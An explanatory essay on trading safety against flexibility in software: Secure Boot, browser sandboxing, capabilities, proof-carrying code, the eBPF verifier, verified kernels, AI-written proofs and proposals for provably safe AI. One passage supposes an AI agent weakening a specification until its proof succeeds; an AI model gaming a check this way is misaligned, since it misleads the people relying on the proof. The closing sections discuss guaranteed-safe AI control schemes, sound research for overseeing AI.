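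Secure Boot, a check that most modern PCs can perform when they start, shows that a designer can keep a check while changing who decides what passes it. The PC's firmware, the built-in software that runs first, stores a list of cryptographic keys. Before starting an operating system, the firmware verifies that the holder of a listed key signed the system's startup code. If malware has altered that code, the code no longer matches its signature, and the PC won't run it.

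Most PCs come with Microsoft's keys. In 2012, Microsoft's certification rules for Windows 8 required makers of ordinary PCs to let a person physically at the machine install other keys or turn the check off. The same rules forbade both on devices with ARM processors, such as tablets. Someone who wrote an operating system could therefore sign it with their own key and run it on an ordinary PC with the protection still on, but they couldn't do this on an ARM tablet.

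| Keys in the firmware | Who can approve a new operating system | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's only | The vendor | The owner can't overrule a refusal |
| The vendor's and the owner's | Either of them | Someone may trick the owner into approving malware |
| The owner's only | The owner | The owner must sign every update to the startup code |

Vendors' argument that criminals will get owners to use an override is a serious one. Phone scams of this kind led Google to slow down the process for installing unregistered apps on Android. The risk also affects people who never wanted an override, and they probably outnumber those who would use it to run something new. Secure Boot reduces the risk because overriding it requires restarting the PC and using a menu that appears before the operating system loads. An ordinary remote-control program can't reach that menu, though a caller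 could still dictate the steps.

Another weakness of a list that only the vendor can change is that governments can pressure the vendor. Zittrain warned in 2006 that control points built for security in democracies would be just as useful to authoritarian governments, which then relied on leaky network filters for censorship. Doctorow mentioned a similar fear about the new PC firmware, that repressive governments would withhold signatures from operating systems without hidden surveillance.

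On the day voting began in Russia's September 2021 election, Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny from their Russian app stores. The app told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. The Russian authorities had demanded its removal and reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff.

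Both companies gave in to the same demand, but Android owners could still install the app from a file obtained elsewhere. Ordinary iPhone owners who didn't already have it had no such alternative. Google's identity check could narrow that difference once it covers every source of apps, because a government could then also press Google to cancel a developer's registration. Android owners would then have to rely on the override.

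## Can a system run any program if it limits what the program can reach?

Phone owners often need Apple's or Google's permission to install an app, but they can open any web page, and its code runs without anyone's approval. Browsers can allow this because they limit which files, devices and other programs the code can reach. This confinement is the main alternative to pre-approval, and it works best for programs that can work on their own. Programs that work on people's own files need more access, and someone has to decide how much.

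### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle of giving each program only the access it needs. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that it would limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to buggy programs as well as malicious ones. It also shortens investigations, because if someone misuses a payroll file, investigators only have to check the few programs that could open it.

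Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a program should start with no access and receive only what someone grants. This is an allowlist of files and devices instead of programs. They preferred a system that errs by refusing legitimate access, because if an administrator forgets to grant something, the program fails and its user complains. In a system that allows whatever isn't forbidden, a forgotten restriction breaks nothing, so it may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

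Desktop computers mostly ignored least privilege for decades. On Windows and Unix, a program typically gets all the rights of the person who starts it (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011, *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*). The accountant's invoice program could therefore read her medical letters, although it only needs the invoices.

### How a browser runs a stranger's code

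Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge, applies least privilege to every page. On Windows it works roughly as follows:

1. The browser puts the page's code in a separate process, which is a running program with its own memory. The main browser process keeps the user's ordinary rights and acts as a *broker* for the page.
2. The browser strips the new process of its rights. Windows decides whether a process may open a file by comparing the file's access list with the process's token, a record of the user and groups it acts for. Chromium removes the token's privileges and disables its groups. Windows then checks each request twice, as Google's engineers explained in Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008). Almost no existing file passes both checks.
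3. The browser closes other routes. It blocks a large family of system calls, which are requests that a program makes to the operating system. It also gives the process an invisible desktop of its own, so the page's code can't send messages to other programs' windows.
4. If the code needs something from outside, it asks the broker, which follows rules fixed before the process started. A rule might permit reading, but not changing, files with a certain name in one folder. The broker can carry out a request, alter it or refuse it.
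5. For personal things, the browser involves the user. A page that wants the camera has to wait until the user agrees. A page that wants a photo gets only the file that the user picks in a window belonging to the browser.

As with an execution monitor, nobody has to work out in advance what a web page's code will do. However, the limits on what a page can reach mean that some kinds of program can't be web pages. A page can be a game, a spreadsheet or a video editor, but it can't be a virus scanner, which has to read other programs' files.

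### What browser confinement costs and how it fails

Chrome's engineers measured the overhead of one large improvement, Site Isolation, which gives each website its own process. They introduced it on desktop computers in July 2018. Until then, pages from different websites could share a process. Earlier that year, researchers had revealed Spectre, a family of processor flaws that could let one page's code read another page's data in the same process.

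In October 2018 the engineers compared Windows users with and without Site Isolation. It increased the number of page processes by up to about 50%, but total memory use rose by only 9–13%, and pages began to appear at most about 2% later. The slowdown was larger for the back button, with a typical fast return to an earlier page taking 227 milliseconds instead of 177. The largest burden was on the developers, who spent five years on the project and changed about 450,000 lines of code.

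Confinement can also block harmless things. Chrome withholds some incoming responses to keep one site's private data out of another site's process. If it relied only on each response's declared type, it would block 20% of responses. It also checks the beginning of each response to see whether the declared type is correct, so it blocks less than 1%, most of which the page would never have used.

Site Isolation also let Chrome restore two features that browser makers had restricted in response to Spectre. They had made pages' clocks less precise and disabled a form of shared memory, which disrupted web applications such as AutoCAD. Phones had less memory to spare, however. When Google brought Site Isolation to Android in 2019, it covered only sites where users enter passwords, according to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019).

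In the six months before Site Isolation launched on desktop, people reported nine bugs that let a page get around the separation between sites. In the six months after, they reported two, and Site Isolation limited the harm from both. These numbers are small, and researchers began to find new kinds of flaws, including ways to make two sites share a process again.

A sandbox also depends on the software that enforces it. The Chromium project warns that a bug in Windows's security checks could let malware out, and that other companies' software, particularly anti-malware products, can accidentally open a way out by loading its own code into every process. In March 2025, Google fixed a flaw that attackers had used to escape Chrome's sandbox on Windows. The security company Kaspersky had found them using it to spy on Russian media outlets, universities and government bodies.

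Such failures create a tradeoff inside the sandbox. Each type of request that the broker accepts makes pages more useful, but it also gives attackers more privileged code to search for mistakes.

### Virtual machines and capabilities

Companies that rent out computing power also run strangers' programs, and their customers expect to choose even the operating system. The companies therefore give each customer a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the real hardware with other virtual machines.

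Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple way to limit what a program can reach. The processor has a special register that holds the lowest memory address a customer's program may use and the number of locations after it. Suppose one customer has locations 0 to 999 and another has 1,000 to 1,999. If the first customer's program tries to access location 1,500, the hardware blocks it. Only a supervisor program can change the register, and it controls access to disks and networks in a similar way. Modern processors use more elaborate tables, but they still check each access against limits that the customer can't change.

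Inside those limits the customer can run anything, so a virtual machine keeps nearly all of the computer's generality. It can also add little delay and use little extra memory. Amazon reported in 2020 that its Firecracker system could start a small virtual machine in about an eighth of a second and added less than five megabytes of memory for each one. But the supervisor can have bugs. In 2015 a security researcher found one, named VENOM, in widely used code for simulating a floppy-disk drive. It could have let a customer break out of a virtual machine.

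A virtual machine also makes sharing harder. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that if a system only isolates its users, each might as well have a private computer. People who want to share some things and protect others need finer controls, such as the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object.

The usual alternative to capabilities is an access list. A program names a file, and the system checks whether the program's user is on that file's list. With capabilities, the program has to present a ticket for the file, and it can't make one itself. A program that holds a single ticket can't reach any other file, even if its user could. Chromium does something close to this when the browser process opens a resource and passes the page's process a handle, which is a reference that lets the page's process use the resource.

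Tickets are easy to pass on, which helps programs cooperate but makes access harder to trace. Saltzer and Schroeder imagine an administrator asking whether a user called O'Hara could ever get access to file X. The administrator has to check both what O'Hara can open today and who could give O'Hara access later. Withdrawing access is awkward too, because doing it immediately may disrupt someone who is still working on the file.

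### Switching off a feature to prevent attacks

Confinement limits the damage an attacker can do after taking over a page's process. Browser makers can also make the takeover harder by switching off features that often contain flaws. The best-measured example is just-in-time (JIT) compilation.

A browser can run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, by interpreting it one instruction at a time. A JIT compiler speeds this up by translating the parts that run most often into processor instructions while the page is running. To make the code faster, it makes assumptions about how the code will behave, and a wrong assumption can let a page read or change memory it shouldn't have access to.

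A browser can in principle run any JavaScript program without just-in-time (JIT) compilation, but it may take longer. Microsoft's Edge team tried browsing this way in 2021. The team found that about 45% of the vulnerabilities recorded since 2019 in V8, the JavaScript engine that Edge shares with Chrome, involved the JIT compiler. Attacks wouldn't necessarily fall by 45% without the compiler, because attackers can turn to the remaining flaws. Scores on one speed test fell by as much as 58%, although the team reported that people rarely noticed a difference in everyday browsing. The slowdown matters mainly on pages that do heavy computing, such as games.

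Apple gives iPhone owners a similar choice in Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022. According to Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode*, the phone blocks most message attachments other than images, stops showing link previews, and turns off JIT compilation except on sites the owner has approved. Other sites can still run their code without it. Apple recommends the mode only to people who may be targets of "mercenary" spyware, which private companies develop for governments.

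Lockdown Mode's record is good so far. In March 2026 Apple said that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, and Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, the head of Amnesty International's security lab, said he had seen no evidence of one. The headline of MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026) goes further than those statements. Spyware makers try to leave no trace, so a successful attack may have gone undetected. Neither statement includes the number of attempts, which matters because even if one attack in ten succeeded, ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time.

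More direct evidence came in 2023, when the research group Citizen Lab investigated attacks with spyware from the company NSO Group. Lockdown Mode had blocked an attempt on one victim's phone and notified the owner, according to gHacks' *Security experts say that Apple's Lockdown Mode blocked NSO spyware*. For a journalist whom a government wants to watch, that protection is probably worth losing link previews. Most people would lose the previews without ever being targeted, so it makes sense that the mode is optional.

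### Splitting one computer into two

A person might instead want full protection for some tasks and full freedom for others. Zittrain's "safe" and "experimental" modes would provide both on one machine, with a physical switch on the keyboard to change between them. The safe (green) mode would run only vetted software, while the experimental (red) mode would run anything, using a different operating system and different data. He compares flipping the switch to putting a car into all-wheel drive before leaving the road.

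Zittrain took the colours from Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft. Lampson's green machine relies on accountability, accepting software and web pages only from sources that someone could punish for misbehaving. Its owner decides how strict to be. People would use the green machine for family records and work, and try anything they liked on the red one, which they would reset if it became infected.

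The division works as long as nothing has to pass between the two sides. Suppose the accountant's invoice program is on the red side and her invoices are on the green side. If she copies the invoices to red, a malicious program can steal them. If she moves the program to green, she is running unvetted software next to her most valuable files. She could test the program on the red side with invented invoices, but that wouldn't help her collect what her clients owe. Even moving a finished spreadsheet from red to green carries some risk, because a spreadsheet can contain a program.

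Lampson acknowledged that nobody knew how to let users move information between the machines without losing too much security. Later experience was not encouraging. *Perspectives on security* (Lampson, 2015) recorded that sharing had won out over isolation, and convenience over security. Lampson meant that the systems people actually used had favored sharing and convenience, which doesn't show that they should have.

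Zittrain also warned that employers might provide only green machines, which would leave new software with fewer potential users. He noted that someone would still have to decide which programs belong on the green side, and so would again have to maintain an approved list.

### Deciding how much access a program needs

The accountant's difficulty is a general objection to confinement. Useful programs often need real power over real data. A mail program has to read and send mail, and a backup program has to read nearly everything. Confinement lets both start, but someone must decide what each may reach. Denying access that a program needs breaks it, but granting that access lets a malicious program misuse it. Confinement therefore moves the tradeoff between safety and usefulness from which programs run to what access they get.

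Writing these decisions down is hard. Schreuders and colleagues note that large applications need so many different resources that detailed rules become long and require expert knowledge. Simply isolating each application is easier, but it doesn't suit people who pass data between several programs. In an earlier study, ten people used Polaris, a confinement tool for Windows designed to be easy to use, and gave it an average usability score of 44.2 out of 100.

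Schreuders and colleagues tested a simpler way to write rules. People describe a program's purpose, such as "Web Browser" or "Image Editor", and a tool translates the description into detailed permissions. Thirty-nine people tried to confine two programs with this tool and with two established Linux tools. They were far more successful with the new tool, and the programs could still do their jobs. But the researchers had designed the new tool themselves, and they recruited mainly computing students, Linux users and security enthusiasts, so other people might struggle more with all three tools.

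Phone makers have tried asking the owner what an app may access. Early versions of Android showed a list of permissions when an app was installed, and agreeing gave the app permanent access. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, in *User-Driven Access Control*, cite research showing that people paid little attention to these lists. Prompts during use can seem pointless, such as a question about the camera when someone has just pressed a button to take a picture. People who see many pointless prompts learn to agree without reading them.

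### Access from the user's own action

A better design can avoid the extra question by treating what the user is already doing as the answer. Suppose someone downloads an unknown photo editor to brighten a picture of a beach. The disk holds 20,000 photos and ten years of tax returns, and on a traditional desktop computer the editor could open all of them. With a secure file picker, it gets access in four steps:

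1. The editor starts without access to any personal files.
2. The user clicks "Open", and the editor asks the operating system to show the picker. The picker can see the disk, but the editor can't see the picker's contents.
3. The user selects the beach photo.
4. The operating system gives the editor a capability for that file alone, so the editor can change it and save it.

The user has only opened a photo in the usual way. If the editor is ransomware, it can spoil one photo instead of 20,000. The editor could still send that photo to its maker if it has internet access. Saltzer and Schroeder use "confinement" only for a stricter arrangement in which a program can use data but can't release it, so they wouldn't call this editor confined unless the system also blocked every way of sending the photo out.

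The picker suits some jobs better than others:

| What the user wants | Access the editor needs | Can the user's action supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten one photo | That photo | Yes |
| Apply a filter to an album | One folder | Yes, if the picker offers folders |
| Reopen yesterday's photo from a menu | Lasting access to that photo | Yes, if the system remembers the earlier choice |
| Find duplicates anywhere on the disk | Every photo | Yes, but the editor then has access to the whole collection |
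| Copy new photos to a server every night | New photos as they arrive | Only through a standing permission |

*The User is Not the Enemy* (Shirley and Evans, 2008) tested whether limiting which files programs can change would interfere with ordinary work. It recorded 60,541 file events on two people's Windows computers during a day of normal use. A rule against changing any existing file would have been broken 11,050 times. Letting programs change files that they or their installers had created reduced this to 47. Letting them also change files that the user had chosen in an open or save window reduced it to 31.

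The open and save windows therefore accounted for only 16 of the rescued changes, but these were mostly to people's own documents, which matter more than a program's temporary files. Thirty-one violations among 60,541 events is a low rate, but it would mean about 15 interruptions per person per day if every violation interrupted someone's work. In a separate test, 34 of 46 harmless programs ran without any violations. Eleven of the others had violations only because they contained a shared Internet Explorer component, and the last was a spyware scanner that deleted other programs' files.

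The same rules would have stopped 27 of 28 malware samples from damaging files. But Shirley and Evans applied the rules to recorded logs, and their prototype couldn't have resisted malware written to evade it. The rules also let every program read every file, so they gave no protection against data theft.

Roesner and colleagues extended the approach from files to cameras, location and text messages. An app can include a camera button in its screen, but the operating system owns the button. Pressing it takes the picture and grants the permission. To prevent tricks, the system activates the button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least a fifth of a second. The system also accepts only presses that come from the real screen or mouse.

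They then examined 100 popular Android apps from 2011 and found that 91 needed personal resources only when the user did something. Three more needed only scheduled access, for example to check the weather at the phone's location. Another could let a separate calendar app display the user's appointments instead of reading them itself. The other five needed permanent access. Because the sample contained only phone apps, it probably makes the problem look easier than it would be on a programmer's computer, where tools often read and change thousands of files without a click for each one.

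A dishonest app can still trick people into granting access. Roesner and colleagues imagine a game of noughts and crosses in which the circles are really location buttons, so every move reveals where the player is. They think this would at least show the developer's bad intentions more clearly than a vague request for permanent access, and so make them easier to punish. The five remaining apps did things like handle incoming text messages or intercept outgoing calls. The owner doesn't click anything at the right moment to grant access for those jobs, so they have to decide beforehand whether to trust the app.

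## Can proofs or simpler languages replace the approved list?

Developers could prove that their programs are safe instead of asking owners to trust them. A small checker could then admit any program with a valid proof, without a list of approved programs or developers. This already works for narrow rules, such as "never touch memory outside this area". It works much less well for rules such as "never cheat the owner", because nobody knows how to write them precisely enough.

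### Proof-carrying code

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy because each step only has to follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) used this difference to develop proof-carrying code, a method that lets strangers add code to an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine.

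In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's process. An entry has two words of memory, a tag and some data. A process may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. Suppose a user wants the kernel to run a few instructions that add one to the data when the tag allows it:

1. The kernel's designer publishes a policy. It contains the rules of logic that proofs may use and a *precondition*, which states what the kernel guarantees when it starts the code. Here the kernel guarantees that the tag is at address *r*, that both words are readable, and that the data word at *r* + 8 is writable if the tag isn't zero.
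2. The author works backwards through the code to build a formula called the *safety predicate*. An instruction that reads an address adds the condition that the address is readable, and one that writes adds the condition that it is writable. If the formula is true, the code can't break the policy.
3. The author proves the formula, usually with software, and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The kernel builds the formula again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves it.
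5. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

In the example, the formula is roughly:

precondition ⇒ readable(*r*) ∧ readable(*r* + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(*r* + 8))

The precondition guarantees all of this, so the proof is short. If someone altered the code to write the data regardless of the tag's value, the kernel would build a formula requiring *r* + 8 to be writable in all cases, and the old proof would not prove that formula. The kernel accepts altered code only if it still obeys the policy.

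Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. Checking a proof took between one and three milliseconds, and the checker was about five pages of code. The usual method at the time, interpreting each filter and checking it as it ran, made filters run about ten times slower. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, or roughly a second of traffic on their network.

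A proof also removes the need to know who wrote a program. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula criticised digital signatures for depending on "personal authority", since trusted people can make mistakes or turn malicious. With proofs, an anonymous volunteer's app could get onto a phone on the same terms as a large company's. But a proof covers only what the policy mentions, so a fake app that charges a subscription for nothing could still come with a valid proof that it never misuses memory.

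Rice's theorem still holds, so some safe programs will arrive without a proof because their programmers couldn't find one. Necula and Lee noted that a programmer can make the proof easier by adding a check that runs with the program, though this slows the program down. Their own filters never needed such checks, but those filters had no loops. To prove something about a loop, someone has to find an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass. Necula and Lee considered the difficulty of writing proofs automatically one of the most serious obstacles to wide use.

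### How Linux checks programs without a proof

Linux lets people load small programs into its kernel without supplying a proof that they are safe. These programs run on a system called eBPF and can filter network traffic, watch for attacks or measure performance. A part of the kernel called the verifier analyzes each program to try to establish that it is safe. Companies run large systems on eBPF. Cilium, for example, uses it to enforce network rules across clusters of machines, and other projects use it for storage and for deciding which task a processor runs next.

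The verifier follows the possible paths through a program and records what each register, a small store inside the processor, could contain at each point. According to the kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, this includes whether the value is a plain number or a pointer to memory, its smallest and largest possible values, and which of its bits are known. The verifier can use one of these facts to narrow another. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a value between 2 and 6 whose last four bits are 0, 1, unknown and 0. Only 4 and 6 fit that pattern, so the verifier can raise the minimum to 4.

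Suppose a program needs to read bytes 12 and 13 of a packet, counting from zero. It must first check that the packet has at least 14 bytes. On the path where the check succeeds, the verifier marks the first 14 bytes as readable. If the author leaves out the check, the verifier rejects the program, even if every packet on that network is long enough.

The verifier also rejects programs that read a register before writing to it, keep a lock they should release, or might run forever. It still uses an approved list, but the list contains the kernel functions each type of program can call instead of the programs themselves. It processes at most a million instructions per program and rejects any program it hasn't finished checking by then.

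### Safe programs that the verifier refuses

In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of Cilium and two other eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers made because the verifier had rejected a safe program. In 27, developers had to split or simplify a program that was too complex to check. BMC, which speeds up a popular data store, needed only two parts by design, but its developers had to break it into seven. In another 22 changes, developers rewrote correct code so that the compiler would translate it into a form the verifier could check.

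Some rejections come from flaws in the verifier. Suppose a register must hold 15, and the program contains instructions for when it holds 10 or less. Those instructions can never run, but older versions of the verifier could miss this, analyze them anyway, and compute the impossible range "from 15 to 10". They then reset the range to "any value", which could make the unreachable code look unsafe and get the program rejected. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe an outage in which the verifier rejected valid Cilium programs after a machine restarted, and a whole cluster lost its network connections. Their fix detects impossible branches before analyzing them and adds about 1.5% to checking time. Linux has adopted the fix's central operation.

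Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked at rejections more broadly in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*. They rebuilt programs from 936 reports, and a recent kernel rejected 235 of the programs. In 191 cases (81%), the program had a bug. The other 44 had correct source code and needed a fix in the compiler (18), the surrounding system (14) or the verifier (12).

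Neither study shows what share of all safe programs the verifier refuses. Jia and colleagues looked only for safe programs with workarounds, and some of Zheng and colleagues' cases came from the kernel's own tests. Programs that developers gave up on are probably missing from both. Still, developers usually seem to have to rewrite a refused program rather than abandon it. Clearer error messages would make rewriting easier. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the verifier's log with a message showing where the safety argument failed, one mid-sized language model repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs at the first attempt, compared with 22 using the log.

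### Unsafe programs that it accepts

The verifier needs complex code to accept useful programs, and complex code is prone to bugs. *Challenges and Paths Toward Memory Safety for eBPF* (Huang, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier had grown to over 22,000 lines, eleven times its original size. Automated tests had exposed 325 memory errors in eBPF, all triggered by programs that the verifier had accepted. An accepted program can also do damage through the kernel functions it calls. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) argued that such calls can break every guarantee the verifier is meant to provide.

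According to Jia, Qin and colleagues, eBPF in practice is no longer meant to accept programs from users without special privileges. An administrator has to load them, and the verifier mainly protects the kernel from honest mistakes. So eBPF, the best-known system for admitting programs by analysis, still relies on trusting whoever supplies them.

Several researchers now want to bring proofs back. In *bpf*, a set of proposed changes to Linux, Sun (2025) keeps the verifier but supplements it with proofs. One test program computes a number that can only be 0 or −134, then includes a branch for −136. The verifier's approximate records allow −136, so it would reject the program because of code in that branch. Under Sun's design, the kernel sends the problem to a large solver outside the kernel, which returns a 715-step proof that the branch can never run. The kernel checks the proof and continues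 verifying the program.

With this help, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, which can contain half a million lines of code, because a checker of about 5,000 lines examines its proofs. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink (2026) goes further and has a program outside the kernel supply the loop invariants and the rest of the safety argument. The prototype handles only some eBPF programs. Fink writes that the central difficulty is defining a safety policy that the proof-writer and the checker can share while Linux keeps changing.

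### Languages in which every program ends

Another approach is to restrict the language so that some kinds of bad program can't be written. In a *total* language, every program finishes. *System T*, a textbook chapter by Robert Harper, describes a small total language in which loops must count down from a number fixed before they start. Every program comes with a proof that it ends, so checking this doesn't require solving the halting problem.

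In return, some programs become impossible to write, including an interpreter for the language itself. Suppose we number all the programs and one of them, E, is an interpreter, so that E(*p*, *n*) is the output of program *p* on input *n*. We could then write a program D with D(*n*) = E(*n*, *n*) + 1. If D's number is *d*, then on input *d* it outputs E(*d*, *d*) + 1. But E(*d*, *d*) is D's output on *d*, so that output would have to be one more than itself. In an ordinary language, D runs forever on *d*, so there is no contradiction. Andrej Bauer (2016) confirmed the result for languages whose programs are coded as numbers or similar plain data, an assumption people often leave unstated.

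The loss is smaller than it sounds, because a total language can still contain an interpreter that stops after a quadrillion steps, which is enough for most purposes. It can also support a web server, which should never finish. In *Total Functional Programming*, Turner separates finite data from *codata*, which can continue forever as long as each next piece arrives in finite time. A server can treat its requests and replies as codata.

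Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, offer some evidence of how often people need the power that simpler languages lack. *Do Smart Contract Languages Need to Be Turing Complete?* (Jansen, Hdhili and colleagues, 2020) analysed 53,575 of them. According to HackerNoon's *Should Smart Contracts Be Non-Turing Complete*, the study found that 35.3% used features that can raise the halting problem. Most of those used "for" loops, which a total language would often allow because many repeat a fixed number of times. Only 3.6% of contracts used recursion. Other software probably needs unlimited loops more often, because contracts are short and users pay for each step.

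Some blockchains use restricted languages. Stacks uses Clarity, which lets users know what a contract call could cost before they run it. But restricting each program doesn't always restrict what the whole system can compute. *Self-Reproducing Coins as Universal Turing Machine* (2018) shows that simple contracts without unbounded loops can simulate any computer if each transaction does one step of the computation and passes its result to the next.

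Guaranteeing that a program ends is also only a small part of making it safe. For example, the disk-wiping program built on Goldbach's conjecture could test just one even number, given as input, each time it runs. It would then always end, and a total language could express it, but whether it is safe on every input would still depend on the conjecture. A total language therefore doesn't make safety decidable. A program that always ends may also take longer than anyone can wait. Restricted languages help most when they also leave out dangerous actions, such as opening files.

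### What verified software has cost

Software with a full proof of correctness exists, but the proofs have taken a great deal of work. In 2009, the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, proved that its C code meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools, for fewer than 10,000 lines of C. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for under 7,000 lines of kernel code.

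The results have been good. In a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, security testers who already controlled one part of a helicopter's computer couldn't break out of that part, because seL4 kept it separate from the others. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported finding hundreds of bugs in compilers by testing them with randomly generated programs. After about six years of processor time, they had found none in CompCert's verified translation steps.

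Few companies will put this much work into verifying ordinary software, and changing the software requires more work. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that provably correct kernels, compilers and cryptography are in use, but that verification remains rare in production systems.

### Proofs written by AI

AI is well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker will reject any proof with an invalid step, so a wrong one does no harm. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls a language model used this way "a tireless, fallible generator of candidates" and says that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. An early sign of this progress came when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of strong human contestants.

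Earlier AI systems for writing proofs about software in the proof assistant Coq used a lot of custom machinery to search for a proof one small step at a time. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) instead gave whole lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a large proof, to Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent was free to write each proof in any way, and it got better results than the specialised systems.

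*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates what proving seL4 might cost with AI. The kernel's proof has roughly 70,000 to 140,000 goals. An existing proof agent cost an average of $12.60 per benchmark problem, which implies a total of $0.9 million to $1.8 million. For comparison, 20 person-years at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $3 million.

That comparison is rough. Many of seL4's goals may be easier than benchmark problems, which would make the estimate too high, but the agent might fail on some goals at any budget. The estimate also assumes that someone has already divided the work into goals, which takes skill. In April 2026, *PROMISE* described AI methods as still far from handling proofs as large as those for whole kernels. Even so, the cost of a proof depends increasingly on the price of running models, which researchers are working to reduce, and less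 on scarce experts.

### A proof of the wrong thing

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to decide what to prove. Suppose a company asks an AI agent for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The company should also have required that the output contain the same items as the input. Someone would soon notice this omission in a sorting program, but a specification for an air-traffic system could have hundreds of such gaps.

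In CompCert, for example, the Utah researchers found a few errors that the proof did not cover. Some were in steps that nobody had verified. Others arose because the formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the proof was valid, but for a processor slightly different from the real one.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* advises special care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof, and says that reviewing specifications is more important than ever. An AI that has trouble proving a program correct could otherwise weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. People may have far fewer lines to read than before, but they need to understand them very well.

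### Provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They wanted to make harmful behaviour mathematically impossible, because even a superintelligent system couldn't get around that. AI would write the programs and the proofs, and people would need to trust only a simple program that checks the proofs. They hoped to extract what a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that the checker could handle, and to build chips that run only approved work.

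*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose first author is the mathematician David Dalrymple, describes a broader family of methods. Each one gives a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, and needs three parts. The robot from the earlier example, in a five-cell corridor with a drop in cell 5, shows what they do:

| Part | What it does | For the robot | How it can be wrong |
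|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings | Cell 4 is slippery | Cell 3 is slippery too |
| Safety specification | States what must not happen | Never enter cell 5 | It doesn't mention a person standing in cell 2 |
| Verifier | Establishes that the AI meets the specification in the model | Works backwards from the drop | It has a bug |

Critics object that nobody has a formal definition of harm. A rule such as "stay out of cell 5" is easy to formalise, but "don't manipulate people" is not, and a definition that is too broad would also forbid ordinary persuasion. Supporters can reply that many valuable jobs, such as keeping a power grid stable, need only a narrow specification. That reply offers much less for a general assistant, whose users may ask for anything. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a UK research programme, suggests limiting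 how likely a harmful outcome is compared with doing nothing. Someone must still decide which outcomes are harmful. The programme treats this as partly a political question, and is interested in ways for the people affected to deliberate over acceptable risks.

A similar objection applies to the world model, because a proof about a model doesn't cover events the model leaves out. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The overall probability of harm could then be as high as about 1%, and improving the proof would hardly lower that limit.

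*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model needn't be complete, only detailed enough for the specification, and that where its makers are unsure, it can allow for more possibilities than will occur. This caution makes the system less useful, however. If the robot's designer isn't sure whether cell 3 is slippery and the model allows for that, the robot loses cell 3 as well as cell 4 and can use only cells 1 and 2. Ammann also proposes monitoring a system while it runs, to check whether observations still match the model. A monitor could detect that the robot had slipped in cell 3, but perhaps only after the robot had slid on towards the drop.

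### What has happened since

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed Dalrymple's approach with £59 million. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems to help with this.

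ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the needed abilities anyway. The £18 million went to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. By May 2026, Ammann had concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and the programme was focusing on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

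The programme has therefore moved towards problems with clearer specifications. A firewall's rules are much easier to state than good behaviour for a general-purpose AI. The shift suggests that AI's growing skill at proofs has so far helped more with verifying software than with verifying AI, though it doesn't refute the original proposal.

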